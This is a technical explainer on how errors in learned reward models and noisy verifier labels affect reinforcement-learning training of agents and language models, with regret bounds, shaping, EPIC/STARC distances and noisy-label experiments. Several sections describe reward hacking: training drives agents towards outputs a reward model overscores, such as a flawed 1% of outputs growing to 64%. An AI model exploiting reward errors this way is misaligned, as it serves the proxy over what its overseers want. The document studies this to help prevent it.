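Labelling accuracy on the training agent's own episodes, as in Kwon and colleagues' negotiation task, gives some information about e(π̂) but very little about e(π*). In that task, the supervised model for the Versatile style labelled about 70% of negotiations correctly, but if the best policy's negotiations were like the versatile ones in that set, e(π*) was at least 87%.

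For a task with H steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1, the errors at each step add up. With e(π) as the error rate averaged over the steps,

regret ≤ H × [e(π*) + e(π̂)] + g.

With error rates of 1% for both policies, the agent can lose up to 2 points of total reward over 100 steps. That is a small loss if it could have earned 100 points. But if the true reward gives only a single point, for success at one step, the agent can't lose more than 1 point anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing even though 99% of the labels are right.

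Graded rewards allow a version of the bound that doesn't depend on which cases come up. Suppose no assigned reward is off by more than δ, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. Then every policy's total discounted reward is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), and regret is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) + g. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves that the best achievable values also change by at most δ/(1 − γ). But the optimal behaviour can change abruptly, because if two answers tie for the highest reward, the smallest change in the reward model can make one of them the only optimal choice.

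Such a jump in behaviour barely lowers the true reward, but it matters when the true reward omits something people care about, such as valid reasoning behind a correct answer. Xu proves that an entropy bonus makes behaviour change gradually with the reward, though it also makes the policy more random. This version of the bound doesn't help when rewards are 0 and 1, because any error has size 1.

### Accuracy on a fixed test set

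Researchers normally know the error rate on a test set and not on the outputs of π* or π̂. Let ε be the error rate on a test distribution D, and let C(π) be the largest number of times by which π makes any output more likely than D does. An output with a wrong label then counts at most C(π) times as much under π as it did in the test, so e(π) ≤ C(π) × ε and

regret ≤ [C(π*) + C(π̂)] × ε + g.

If neither policy makes any output more than three times as likely as it was in the test, a test error of 1% limits the regret to 6 points plus the gap. But training is meant to make some outputs far more likely. If the trained agent always produces an output that had a probability of one in a thousand in the test, C(π̂) is 1,000, and a test error of 1% guarantees nothing about the regret.

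*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low worst-case regret. It also proves that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still produce an agent with high regret. It shows that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for leaving a reference policy.

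A one-step task shows why both main results hold. Suppose every output has a probability of at least p under D. If the test error is below p, no output can have a wrong label, because one wrong label would raise the error to at least p. The regret is then at most the optimisation gap. For the opposite result, fix any test error ε above zero and choose D so that some incorrect output has a probability below ε. Let the reward model score that output slightly above all others and be exact everywhere else. Its test error is below ε, but an agent that maximises its rewards perfectly always chooses the incorrect output.

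The guarantee exists, but the accuracy it requires depends on the probability of the rarest output. There are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens if each token can be any of 50,000. Their average probability is one in 10^470, so the rarest is at most that probable, and no test could establish an error rate that low.

One might hope that a cleverer proof, or a cleverer way of using the reward model, would remove the dependence on coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that neither can. They consider a language model, a reward model with a known mean squared error on the language model's own outputs, and any method of choosing an answer to a prompt with their help. For every such method there is a true reward, consistent with that error, under which the regret is at least

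¼ × √(C × mean squared error).

Here C is the average, over the comparison policy's outputs, of an output's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the language model. The result holds for values of C from 16 up to the largest possible. If the comparison policy always gives an answer that the language model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the guaranteed loss is then 0.25 on a reward scale that spans at least 0 to 1. This is a worst case over possible true rewards, so a particular method may do much better on a particular task.

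### What regularisation changes

Regularisation here means a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty limits how much more likely any output can become, which keeps the coverage ratio down. How well this works depends on the penalty's weight and distance measure.

The usual measure in language-model training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the trained policy's outputs, the logarithm of how much more likely training has made each one. As before, β is the weight of the penalty, and the optimal policy weights each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model usually gives a good output, with a true reward of 0, but has a small probability of giving a bad one, with a true reward of −1. An automatic judge scores the good output correctly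 but gives the bad ones a positive score.

Suppose that the bad outputs start with a total probability of 1% and that the judge scores them +1. On the starting model's outputs, the judge is right 99% of the time. The effect of training depends on β:

| Penalty weight β | Share of bad outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The share reaches one half when β falls to about 0.22. If the bad outputs had started at 0.01%, it would reach one half at about 0.11. Making the judge's test error a hundred times smaller only lets the designer halve the penalty, because training multiplies the bad outputs' starting probability by a factor that is exponential in 1/β.

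Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a general bound for this kind of training:

regret ≤ C × V / (2β).

V is the variance, over the labelled distribution, of the difference between true and assigned reward, so a constant error doesn't affect it. C is again a coverage ratio, but here it is the largest for any policy produced by training on the true reward, the assigned reward or a mixture of them. In the example above, with β = 0.5, the bound is 0.28 and the actual regret is 0.10. With β = 0.1, the bound is about 20, which is too loose to be useful, since the actual regret is 1.45.

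This regret is more lenient than the one in the basic bound because it includes the penalty and compares the agent with the best policy under the same penalty. A very heavy penalty keeps both policies near the starting policy, so the regret is close to zero even if the starting policy was bad.

The example also shows how many labels it can take to find rare errors. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad outputs, β is 0.1, and human experts correct the judge's score only on the outputs they see. The theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that, with 95% probability, about 7,100 labels on the starting model's outputs would still leave an agent that is bad at least 96% of the time. About 1,500 labels would be enough, with the same probability, if the experts saw outputs from an "envelope" distribution, which weights each output by the highest probability it could reach under any reward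 close enough to the judge's, provided the range of rewards considered is wide enough. These numbers are illustrative, because a real reward model would also generalise from the labels to similar outputs.

KL divergence is a poor match for the harm that a rare error can do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap between a policy's assigned and true reward is at most

√((1 + χ²) × mean squared error),

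where the error is over the starting policy's outputs and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of π(y)² / π₀(y) over all outputs y, minus 1, with π₀ as the starting policy. Compare an agent that settles on an output with a starting probability of 1% and one that settles on a one-in-a-million output. The KL divergence is 4.6 for the 1% output and 13.8 for the one-in-a-million output, so it triples. χ² rises from 99 to about a million, and the possible overestimate grows a hundredfold.

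Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a guarantee on χ² for tasks with many steps. They start from the correlation c between assigned and true rewards over the steps that a base policy takes. To see how it works, express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The assigned reward is then c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Training can raise the average of this remainder by at most √χ², where χ² compares how often the two policies take each action in each situation. Rearranging gives

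rise in true reward ≥ [rise in assigned reward − √((1 − c²) × χ²)] / c.

Suppose c is 0.9. This corresponds to a labelling accuracy of 95% if right and wrong cases are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally common. If training raises the assigned reward by 1.5 standard deviations with χ² = 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.7 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the formula gives a negative number, so it no longer rules out a fall in the true reward. A weaker correlation requires a heavier penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as √(1 − c²) times the standard deviation of the assigned reward.

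This guarantees improvement on the base policy, which is a much weaker guarantee than low regret. But the designer needs to know only how well the rewards agree on the base policy's own behaviour, and can measure that from a sample. Laidlaw and colleagues report that χ² regularisation on visited situations gave better true rewards than the usual penalty on action probabilities in four settings, including language-model training. Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about picking one answer from N samples. Taking the answer with the highest assigned reward gives worse results as N grows past a critical size, while a selection rule based on χ² achieves the best possible guarantee and doesn't deteriorate as N grows.

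### Wrong labels that do no harm

The bounds so far count every difference between the two rewards as an error, including those that cannot change the best policy, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length. If episode lengths vary, the constant can change the best policy, because an extra point per step rewards the agent for making the episode last.

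The potential shaping mentioned earlier, also called potential-based shaping, is less obvious. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Over an episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. Only the potentials of the starting state and the final state remain. The agent can't change the starting state, and if every final state has a potential of zero, the agent's choices cannot affect what shaping adds to the total.

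For example, suppose an agent starts at S and can go left through A to a goal, or right through B to a dead end. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, with no discounting. The potential is −5 at A, 5 at B and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | −5 |
| A to goal | 1 | 6 |
| S to B | 0 | 5 |
| B to dead end | 0 | −5 |
| Total going left | 1 | 1 |
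| Total going right | 0 | 0 |

Every label is wrong, so labelling accuracy is 0%, and the mean squared error is 25. The first step earns more in the wrong direction. An agent that maximises its total reward still goes left, with no regret. This result requires the condition on final states. If the potential at the goal were −2, going left would total −1 and the agent would prefer the dead end.

An agent that only looks one step ahead would go right in this example. Shaping preserves the best policy but can make it harder or easier to learn, and any resulting failure is part of the optimisation gap.

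Such differences also arise outside contrived cases. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is infinite. A label-by-label comparison can therefore penalise a learned reward for a difference that more data would not have corrected.

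### EPIC and STARC

EPIC and STARC measure the distance between reward functions, ignoring harmless differences. Both convert each reward to a standard form in which shaping cancels out, then compare the standard forms without regard to scale.

EPIC, the method of Gleave and colleagues, adjusts the reward for each step by the average rewards of steps that leave its current state and its next state. If shaping raises the reward for one step, it changes those averages by an offsetting amount. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of steps and converts it to a distance,

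√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

K is another coverage ratio. It has to be large enough that, for every step, K times the step's probability in the chosen distribution is at least its probability at any time under the best policy for either reward. If all steps are equally likely in the chosen distribution, K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier in front of the distance can then reach 64 million. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does. For the distances that occur in practice, evidence about regret has to come from experiments.

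In one experiment, an agent had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured how far each reward was from the true reward on steps taken by a random policy, by an expert, and by a mixture of the two. They then trained agents on the same rewards. An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2, where higher is better.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Trained agent's true score |
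|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, using states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward went with a good agent, whichever policy supplied the steps. The researchers built a fifth reward, Mirage, by hand to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The random policy rarely reached that state and the expert reached it even less often, so on their steps Mirage looked closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards did. The mixture visited enough states to reveal the difference.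 EPIC ignores harmless differences between rewards, but it can still miss harmful ones in states that the steps rarely reach.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that use the environment's actual transitions. One member fixes an arbitrary policy, such as acting at random, and computes each state's value, which is the expected total reward from following that policy from there. It then replaces the reward for each step with that reward minus the current state's value plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states the action might lead to. In the corridor example with a random policy, the true reward and the shaped reward both become 0.5 for going left from S, −0.5 for going right and 0 for the other two steps, so the distance between them is zero.

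The averaging also removes differences in how reward is distributed across an action's possible next states when the expected reward is the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same effect as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, but the EPIC distance between these rewards is not zero. Shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution are the only changes that preserve the ranking of all policies, so a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards give the same ranking.

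Skalse and colleagues prove guarantees in both directions for tasks with finitely many states and actions. Take any two policies, and suppose the learned reward ranks the second at least as high as the first. Moving from the first to the second then loses at most

U × (range of achievable true reward) × (STARC distance),

where U is a constant for the environment. Conversely, some such pair of policies always loses at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC has neither property under this definition of regret. Its bound scales with the size of the true reward, which can be enormous even when all policies earn nearly the same total.

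The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies. Training may never produce that pair, so a large STARC distance indicates a risk but doesn't prove that a particular agent will be bad.

To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. When EPIC and STARC measured distance in the same way, their correlations with regret were 0.778 and 0.856. STARC reached 0.873 with a better way of measuring distance. The distances are harder to estimate in larger tasks. In a simulated robot arm, the sampled distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, and the distance to the negated reward was 1.71. The estimates correctly ranked the shaped copy as closer to the true reward, but a distance of 0.90 does not show that the two are equivalent.

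### An experiment with reversed labels

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use shaping to train agents that control simulated robot arms. The agents earn a true reward of 1 for each step in which an object is in its goal position, so an agent that never gets the object there by chance has nothing to learn from. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, therefore compares pairs of images from the agent's episodes and chooses the one closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko fit a preference model to these choices and use its output, mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9, as the potential, except in final states, where the potential is zero. They train the agent on the true reward plus the shaping.

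To isolate the effect of labelling accuracy, they replaced the vision-language model with a program that started with the correct label and reversed it at a set rate. The task was opening a door, with 20 training runs at each level of accuracy. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning, with clear gains at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, the shaping encouraged agents to avoid the goal, and they tended to learn more slowly at first than agents with only the true reward. But even when every label was wrong, agents still learned the task and eventually outperformed those without shaping, possibly because shaping in any direction made them explore more.

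The agent could learn despite such inaccurate labels because they never replaced the true reward. The experiment shows that the effect of a given labelling accuracy can depend on how the labels enter training, not that an agent can learn a task from reversed labels alone. The paper's comparison with an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, illustrates this. RL-VLM-F also learns from a vision-language model's choices, but it uses the preference model's output directly as the reward, so errors can change the best policy. It is meant for tasks without a true reward to train on, so Müller and Kudenko added the true reward to its output to make the comparison fair.

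With real vision-language labels and five runs per configuration, direct use helped about as much as shaping in two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave. It interfered with learning in three others, pressing a button, turning on a burner and flicking a light switch. Labelling accuracy, measured on separate sets of images, was not consistently higher in the tasks where direct use helped. It was 55% for the window and 75% for the microwave, compared with 59% for the button, 70% for the burner and 60% for the light switch. Shaping improved on the true reward alone in all five tasks.

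## How much random labelling error can an agent tolerate?

An agent can learn from labels with many random errors, provided that right outputs still earn a reward more often than wrong ones. Researchers test this by reversing a chosen fraction of accurate labels and measuring the accuracy of an agent trained on them. With 10% or 20% of the labels reversed, agents have often finished within a few points of those trained on clean labels, and one model lost only about 4 points at 40%. Labelling accuracy predicts these results poorly. A better predictor is J, which is one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate.

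### The signal in a noisy label

Errors are random, in the sense used here, if they depend only on whether the output is right. A wrong output then earns a reward with probability FPR, the false positive rate. A right output earns one with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. If r is the true reward, 0 or 1, one formula covers both cases:

expected label = FPR + J × r, with J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

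Many training methods compare each reward with an average. If a share p of the agent's outputs are right, the average label is FPR + J × p, and subtracting it leaves

expected label − average label = J × (r − p).

With perfect labels, the signal would be r − p, so random errors multiply the signal by J. A perfect labeller has a J of 1. A labeller that rewards right and wrong outputs equally often has a J of 0, and its labels carry no information about which outputs are right. If J is negative, the labeller rewards wrong outputs more often than right ones, and training makes the agent worse.

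Labelling accuracy depends on p, but J does not. Suppose 70% of the agent's outputs are wrong. All three of these labellers then have the same labelling accuracy:

| Labeller | False positive rate | False negative rate | Labelling accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| Makes both errors equally often | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Never rejects a right output | 43% | 0% | 70% | 0.57 |

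The supervised model that labelled the Versatile negotiating style for Kwon and colleagues was close to the first row.

A more accurate labeller can have a lower J. If only 10% of outputs are right, a labeller with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 98% is 86% accurate, but its J is −0.03. A labeller that accepts every right output and 60% of the wrong ones is 46% accurate, and its J is 0.4. Accuracy and J are equivalent only when the two error rates are equal or half of the outputs are right. In those cases J = 2 × accuracy − 1, so 90% accuracy gives a J of 0.8 and 60% gives 0.2.

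### How group normalisation changes the scaling

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that compares outputs to the same prompt, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected gap between a right and a wrong output then becomes

J / √(q × (1 − q)), with q = FPR + J × p.

Here q is the share of outputs that earn a reward. Two labellers with the same J can have different values of q, so they can give the agent signals of different strength.

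Two labellers can have the same J of 0.3 but keep different amounts of the signal that perfect labels would give. Suppose the agent is right 12.8% of the time. The first labeller rejects 70% of correct outputs and makes no other errors, so it rewards about 4% of all outputs. The second rewards 70% of incorrect outputs and makes no other errors, so it rewards about 74%. The first labeller's rewards are nearly all the same, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it enlarges the signal. As a result, the first labeller keeps 52% of the signal and the second keeps 23%. Once the agent is right more than half the time, the second labeller keeps more.

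The formula assumes large groups. When groups have eight members, about 73% of the first labeller's groups contain no reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. Averaged over all groups of eight, the first labeller keeps about 33% of the clean signal and the second about 27%.

### Random errors in code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They marked each program with unit tests, then changed marks at random, independently for each program. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The starting model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems at the first attempt. The labelling accuracies below were calculated from the error rates and that 12.8%, so they describe the labels at the start of training.

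| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Labelling accuracy at the start | Agent accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 81% | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 91% | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 39% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 41% | 0.2% |

Agent accuracy follows J throughout the table. Labelling accuracy is badly misleading in two comparisons. Training on labels that were 91% accurate produced a worse agent than training on labels that were 81% accurate, and labels that were 39% accurate improved the agent while labels that were 41% accurate made it much worse.

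The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating agent may write longer outputs that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these outputs a reward of zero even if they were heading towards a right answer, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

#### Do false positives cost more?

At a J of 0.3, the agent with only false positives finished 1.4 points below the agent with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their result on the last stage of learning, where the share of wrong outputs after t steps shrinks as 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only as 1/t if there are some. But that result favours the agent with only false positives, which did worse.

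Group normalisation is a better explanation. All of these agents were wrong on most problems, and in that range the formula gives the weaker signal to the labeller that makes false positives. The same formula predicts that false negatives should cost more once an agent is right most of the time, which this experiment could not test. The finding that false positives are costlier at equal J is therefore safest for agents that usually fail. (It also concerns random errors only. A false positive that the agent can learn to trigger is far more dangerous.)

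### Errors shared by a whole group

Plesner and colleagues held the error rate fixed and varied which labelling errors occurred together. They trained two models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, using groups of 16 programs, and rewarded each program with the share of tests it passed. Each test result had a 10% chance of being reversed, so labelling accuracy was 90% and J was 0.8 throughout. The scores are the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems at the end of training.

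| What each reversal covered | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reversals | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests, for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that covered a whole group did less damage than errors in single programs, though the size of the difference is uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs. A plausible explanation is that reversing every result in a group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which flips the sign of every comparison in the group but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If one group in ten is reversed, the other nine push the agent the right way and that one pushes it the opposite way by the same amount, so on average 80% of the clean signal remains.

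Mislabelling individual programs creates reward differences between equally correct programs. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, reversing every label leaves the rewards equal and has no effect on training. Reversing only one label gives that program a reward of zero, nearly four standard deviations below the group's average, and pushes the agent strongly away from a correct program. With a 10% error rate, more than 80% of such groups contain at least one reversal. These pushes tend to cancel over many groups, but they add a lot of randomness to training, and add more as the agent improves.

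Real checkers probably fall between the two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of rule-based checking in which errors within groups of eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though the question's difficulty may account for some of that.

With group-level reversals, Plesner and colleagues also raised the error rate for Qwen3 8B in steps. They averaged each run's score over two fixed checkpoints late in training, which avoids picking out lucky moments:

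| Share of groups reversed | J | Late score | Change from clean labels, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 points (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 points (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 points (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 points (−13.1 to −3.8) |

At 40% noise, the agents' best first-attempt score was 75.6%, against 81.4% with clean labels. Given 16 attempts per problem, both groups solved 89.4%. The agents trained on noisy labels could still produce the right programs but did so less reliably, as one would expect if noise had slowed the shift of probability towards right outputs. A small check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, found almost no difference between clean labels (60.0%) and 30% noise (60.3%), from a starting score of 54.0%.

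#### The grid of false positive and false negative rates

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on 25 combinations of the two error rates, with each rate between 5% and 50%. When both rates are 50%, J is 0 and the theory predicts no learning, but the agent's score rose from 0.487 to 0.781.

This is partly because the grid lists each run's best checkpoint. In the main series, agents with half of their groups reversed reached a best score of 0.599 on average but had fallen to 0.355 by the late checkpoints, with very large differences between runs. A run with a high best score can therefore still end badly. The corner value is also an average of only two runs, which shared a random seed.

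In that corner, J was 0 for the test results but not for the reward as a whole, because outputs without a properly marked block of code received a penalty of −0.25 that the researchers never reversed. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before finishing its answer, so it could raise its true score a good deal just by learning to finish, regardless of the noise in the test results.

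The grid's design rules out a comparison of false positives with false negatives. For each group, the researchers made one random decision on whether to turn all failures into passes and another on whether to turn all passes into failures. If only one of these changes happened, every tested program in the group got the same reward, and it made no difference which change it was. If both happened, the whole group was reversed. Exchanging the two error rates therefore leaves the agent with practically the same mixture of signals. The scores support this, as neither type of error was consistently worse. With 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, the agent reached 0.896, against 0.878 with the rates exchanged. With 50% false negatives and 15% false positives, it reached 0.860, against 0.886 with the rates exchanged. The grid therefore does not contradict Rad and colleagues, who drew errors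 separately for each program.

### Reversals question by question

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied noisy rewards for language models that learn to reason. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and Xie's team reversed the rewards of whole questions and trained with proximal policy optimisation, which compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. With 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

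The average J is 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so J alone would predict the opposite order. But the average hides large differences between questions. On a reversed question, J is −1 because every right answer loses its reward and every wrong one gains it. The agent improves on reversed questions only if what it learns on the others carries over, which the formula does not account for.

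The effect of labelling error also depends on the model's earlier training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which completely random rewards, with a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen model had been trained on the test problems, because it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model can improve that much with labels that contain no information, a good score under 40% noise is weak evidence that the labels caused the improvement.

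*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar split between model families with a different kind of error. For a chosen share of 2,048 training prompts, the researchers sampled 96 answers from the model and used its most common wrong answer as the label. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong. Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems, which suggests they learned the wrong answers.

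Those errors are not random in the sense of the formula, because the same wrong answer earns the reward every time. Zhu and Kang, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, also used wrong answers drawn from the model's own mistakes. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive, while Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough. Gupta and Joshi attribute the apparent conflict to a difference in the kind of noise, which seems right.

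Plesner and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on code with group-level reversals, and its best scores stayed between 0.643 and 0.678 at the error rates they tried, against 0.658 with clean labels. They redrew the reversals each time a problem came up. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they ran each noisy setting only once and the score had dropped to 0.505 by the end even with clean labels. Still, it suggests that the collapse found by Lv and colleagues depended on the training set-up as well as the model.

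### Slower learning or a lower end point?

Rad and colleagues argue that random errors with a positive J change the rate of learning but not its end point. In their equations, the share of wrong outputs always falls to zero eventually, as long as the agent sometimes finds a right output and training does not penalize it for moving away from its starting policy.

However, labelling errors can make learning much slower. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. With both error rates at 25%, their full equation gives exactly a doubling when half of the outputs are right, but the delay grows as the agent improves. Going from 50% wrong outputs to 1% takes about 5 times as many steps as with clean labels, and getting down to 0.1% takes about 14 times as many. Under a fixed training budget, slower learning therefore means a lower final score. None of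 the agents trained on noisy labels in their experiment had caught up after 1,410 steps, and the researchers leave open whether they ever would.

A penalty for leaving the starting policy changes where training ends. As before, the optimal policy under penalty weight β scales each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Replacing the reward with the expected label, FPR + J × r, multiplies the odds of a right output over a wrong one by exp(J/β), since the FPR part is common to both. Random noise therefore has the same effect as raising the penalty weight to β/J with clean labels. With β = 0.2, an agent that starts with 10% right outputs ends at 94% with clean labels. With a J of 0.4 it ends at 45%, and further training will not close the gap. Rad and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusion for GRPO, where the penalty holds the agent's accuracy at a point between its starting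 value and 100%.

This helps reconcile their theory with the results of El Mansouri and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. In that study, random reversals lowered final scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Training had a fixed length and a penalty but no clipping, which usually limits how far one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the training set-up.

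### Correcting for known error rates

If the two error rates are known, a simple adjustment removes the bias from the labels:

corrected label = (label − FPR) / J.

The corrected reward equals the true reward on average. With both error rates at 40%, the correction changes a label of 1 to 3 and a label of 0 to −2. This puts the labels five times as far apart, so the randomness grows along with the signal. When J is the same for every prompt and there is no penalty, the correction has much the same effect as a larger step size. With a penalty, it restores the intended balance between reward and penalty.

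In GRPO the correction has to come after the group normalisation. It would have no effect if it came before, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation undo any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

Cai and colleagues also tested a version of the correction that needs only the false negative rate, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Gupta and Joshi explain that a trainer can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. When the checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the agent scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points. On the labels that Zhu and Kang built from the model's own mistakes, this version failed even with the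 true error rates.

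## Why can a reward model that tests well fail during training?

A reward model can test well and still fail because training changes the outputs it has to score. A test measures labelling accuracy on one set of outputs, often from the starting agent. Training then moves the agent towards the outputs that the reward model scores highest. Some of these are unlike anything the reward model learned from, so its scores for them are unreliable. Labelling accuracy can also fall because training makes outputs more common when the reward model scores them too highly.

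### Accuracy falls as the agent moves

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a task small enough to plot. The agent picks a point in a square, and the true reward is a surface with many peaks. At first the agent picks points around the centre. The reward model, a neural network with only four hidden units, learns from comparisons between pairs of these points.

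The reward model accurately ranks pairs of choices from the starting agent. As training moves the agent away from the centre, the reward model's ranking accuracy on the agent's current choices drops quickly. The true reward improves at first and then gets worse.

After 200,000 samples, Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model on the same comparisons, but gave each one a weight:

weight = [π(y) × π(y′)] / [π₀(y) × π₀(y′)],

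where y and y′ are the two points, π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. Comparisons between points that the agent now favours count for more, so the new model fits them better. With the retrained model the agent improved again, and after three rounds it was close to the best possible policy. An agent that kept the original reward model stagnated.

Since retraining used no new labels, the old ones must already have contained information about the region the agent had moved into. The first model made little use of it because four hidden units can't fit the whole surface, and the best overall fit favoured the centre, where most of the data lay. More labels of the same kind would not have helped. Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons from the starting agent, the model that best fits those comparisons is generally not the one that best fits the later outputs.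 A larger network might avoid this problem, but it would still have to extrapolate to outputs that the starting agent almost never produces, and weighting the existing comparisons can't replace the missing ones.

A verifier can also catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no access to reference answers and caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more plausible. This comparison was between different models, not stages of one training run.

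### Errors that pay become more common

The second cause can occur even when all the outputs are familiar. Suppose that 69% of an agent's outputs are wrong in ordinary ways and the reward model scores them 0, while 30% are right and score 1. The remaining 1% are also wrong, but share a flaw that earns them a score of 2. Training uses the penalty described earlier, with weight β, and a smaller β allows the agent to move further.

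| Penalty weight β | Average assigned score | Right outputs | Flawed outputs | Ranking accuracy on the agent's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.32 | 30% | 1% | 98.6% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 52% | 5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 64% | 16% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 1.62 | 35% | 64% | 2% |
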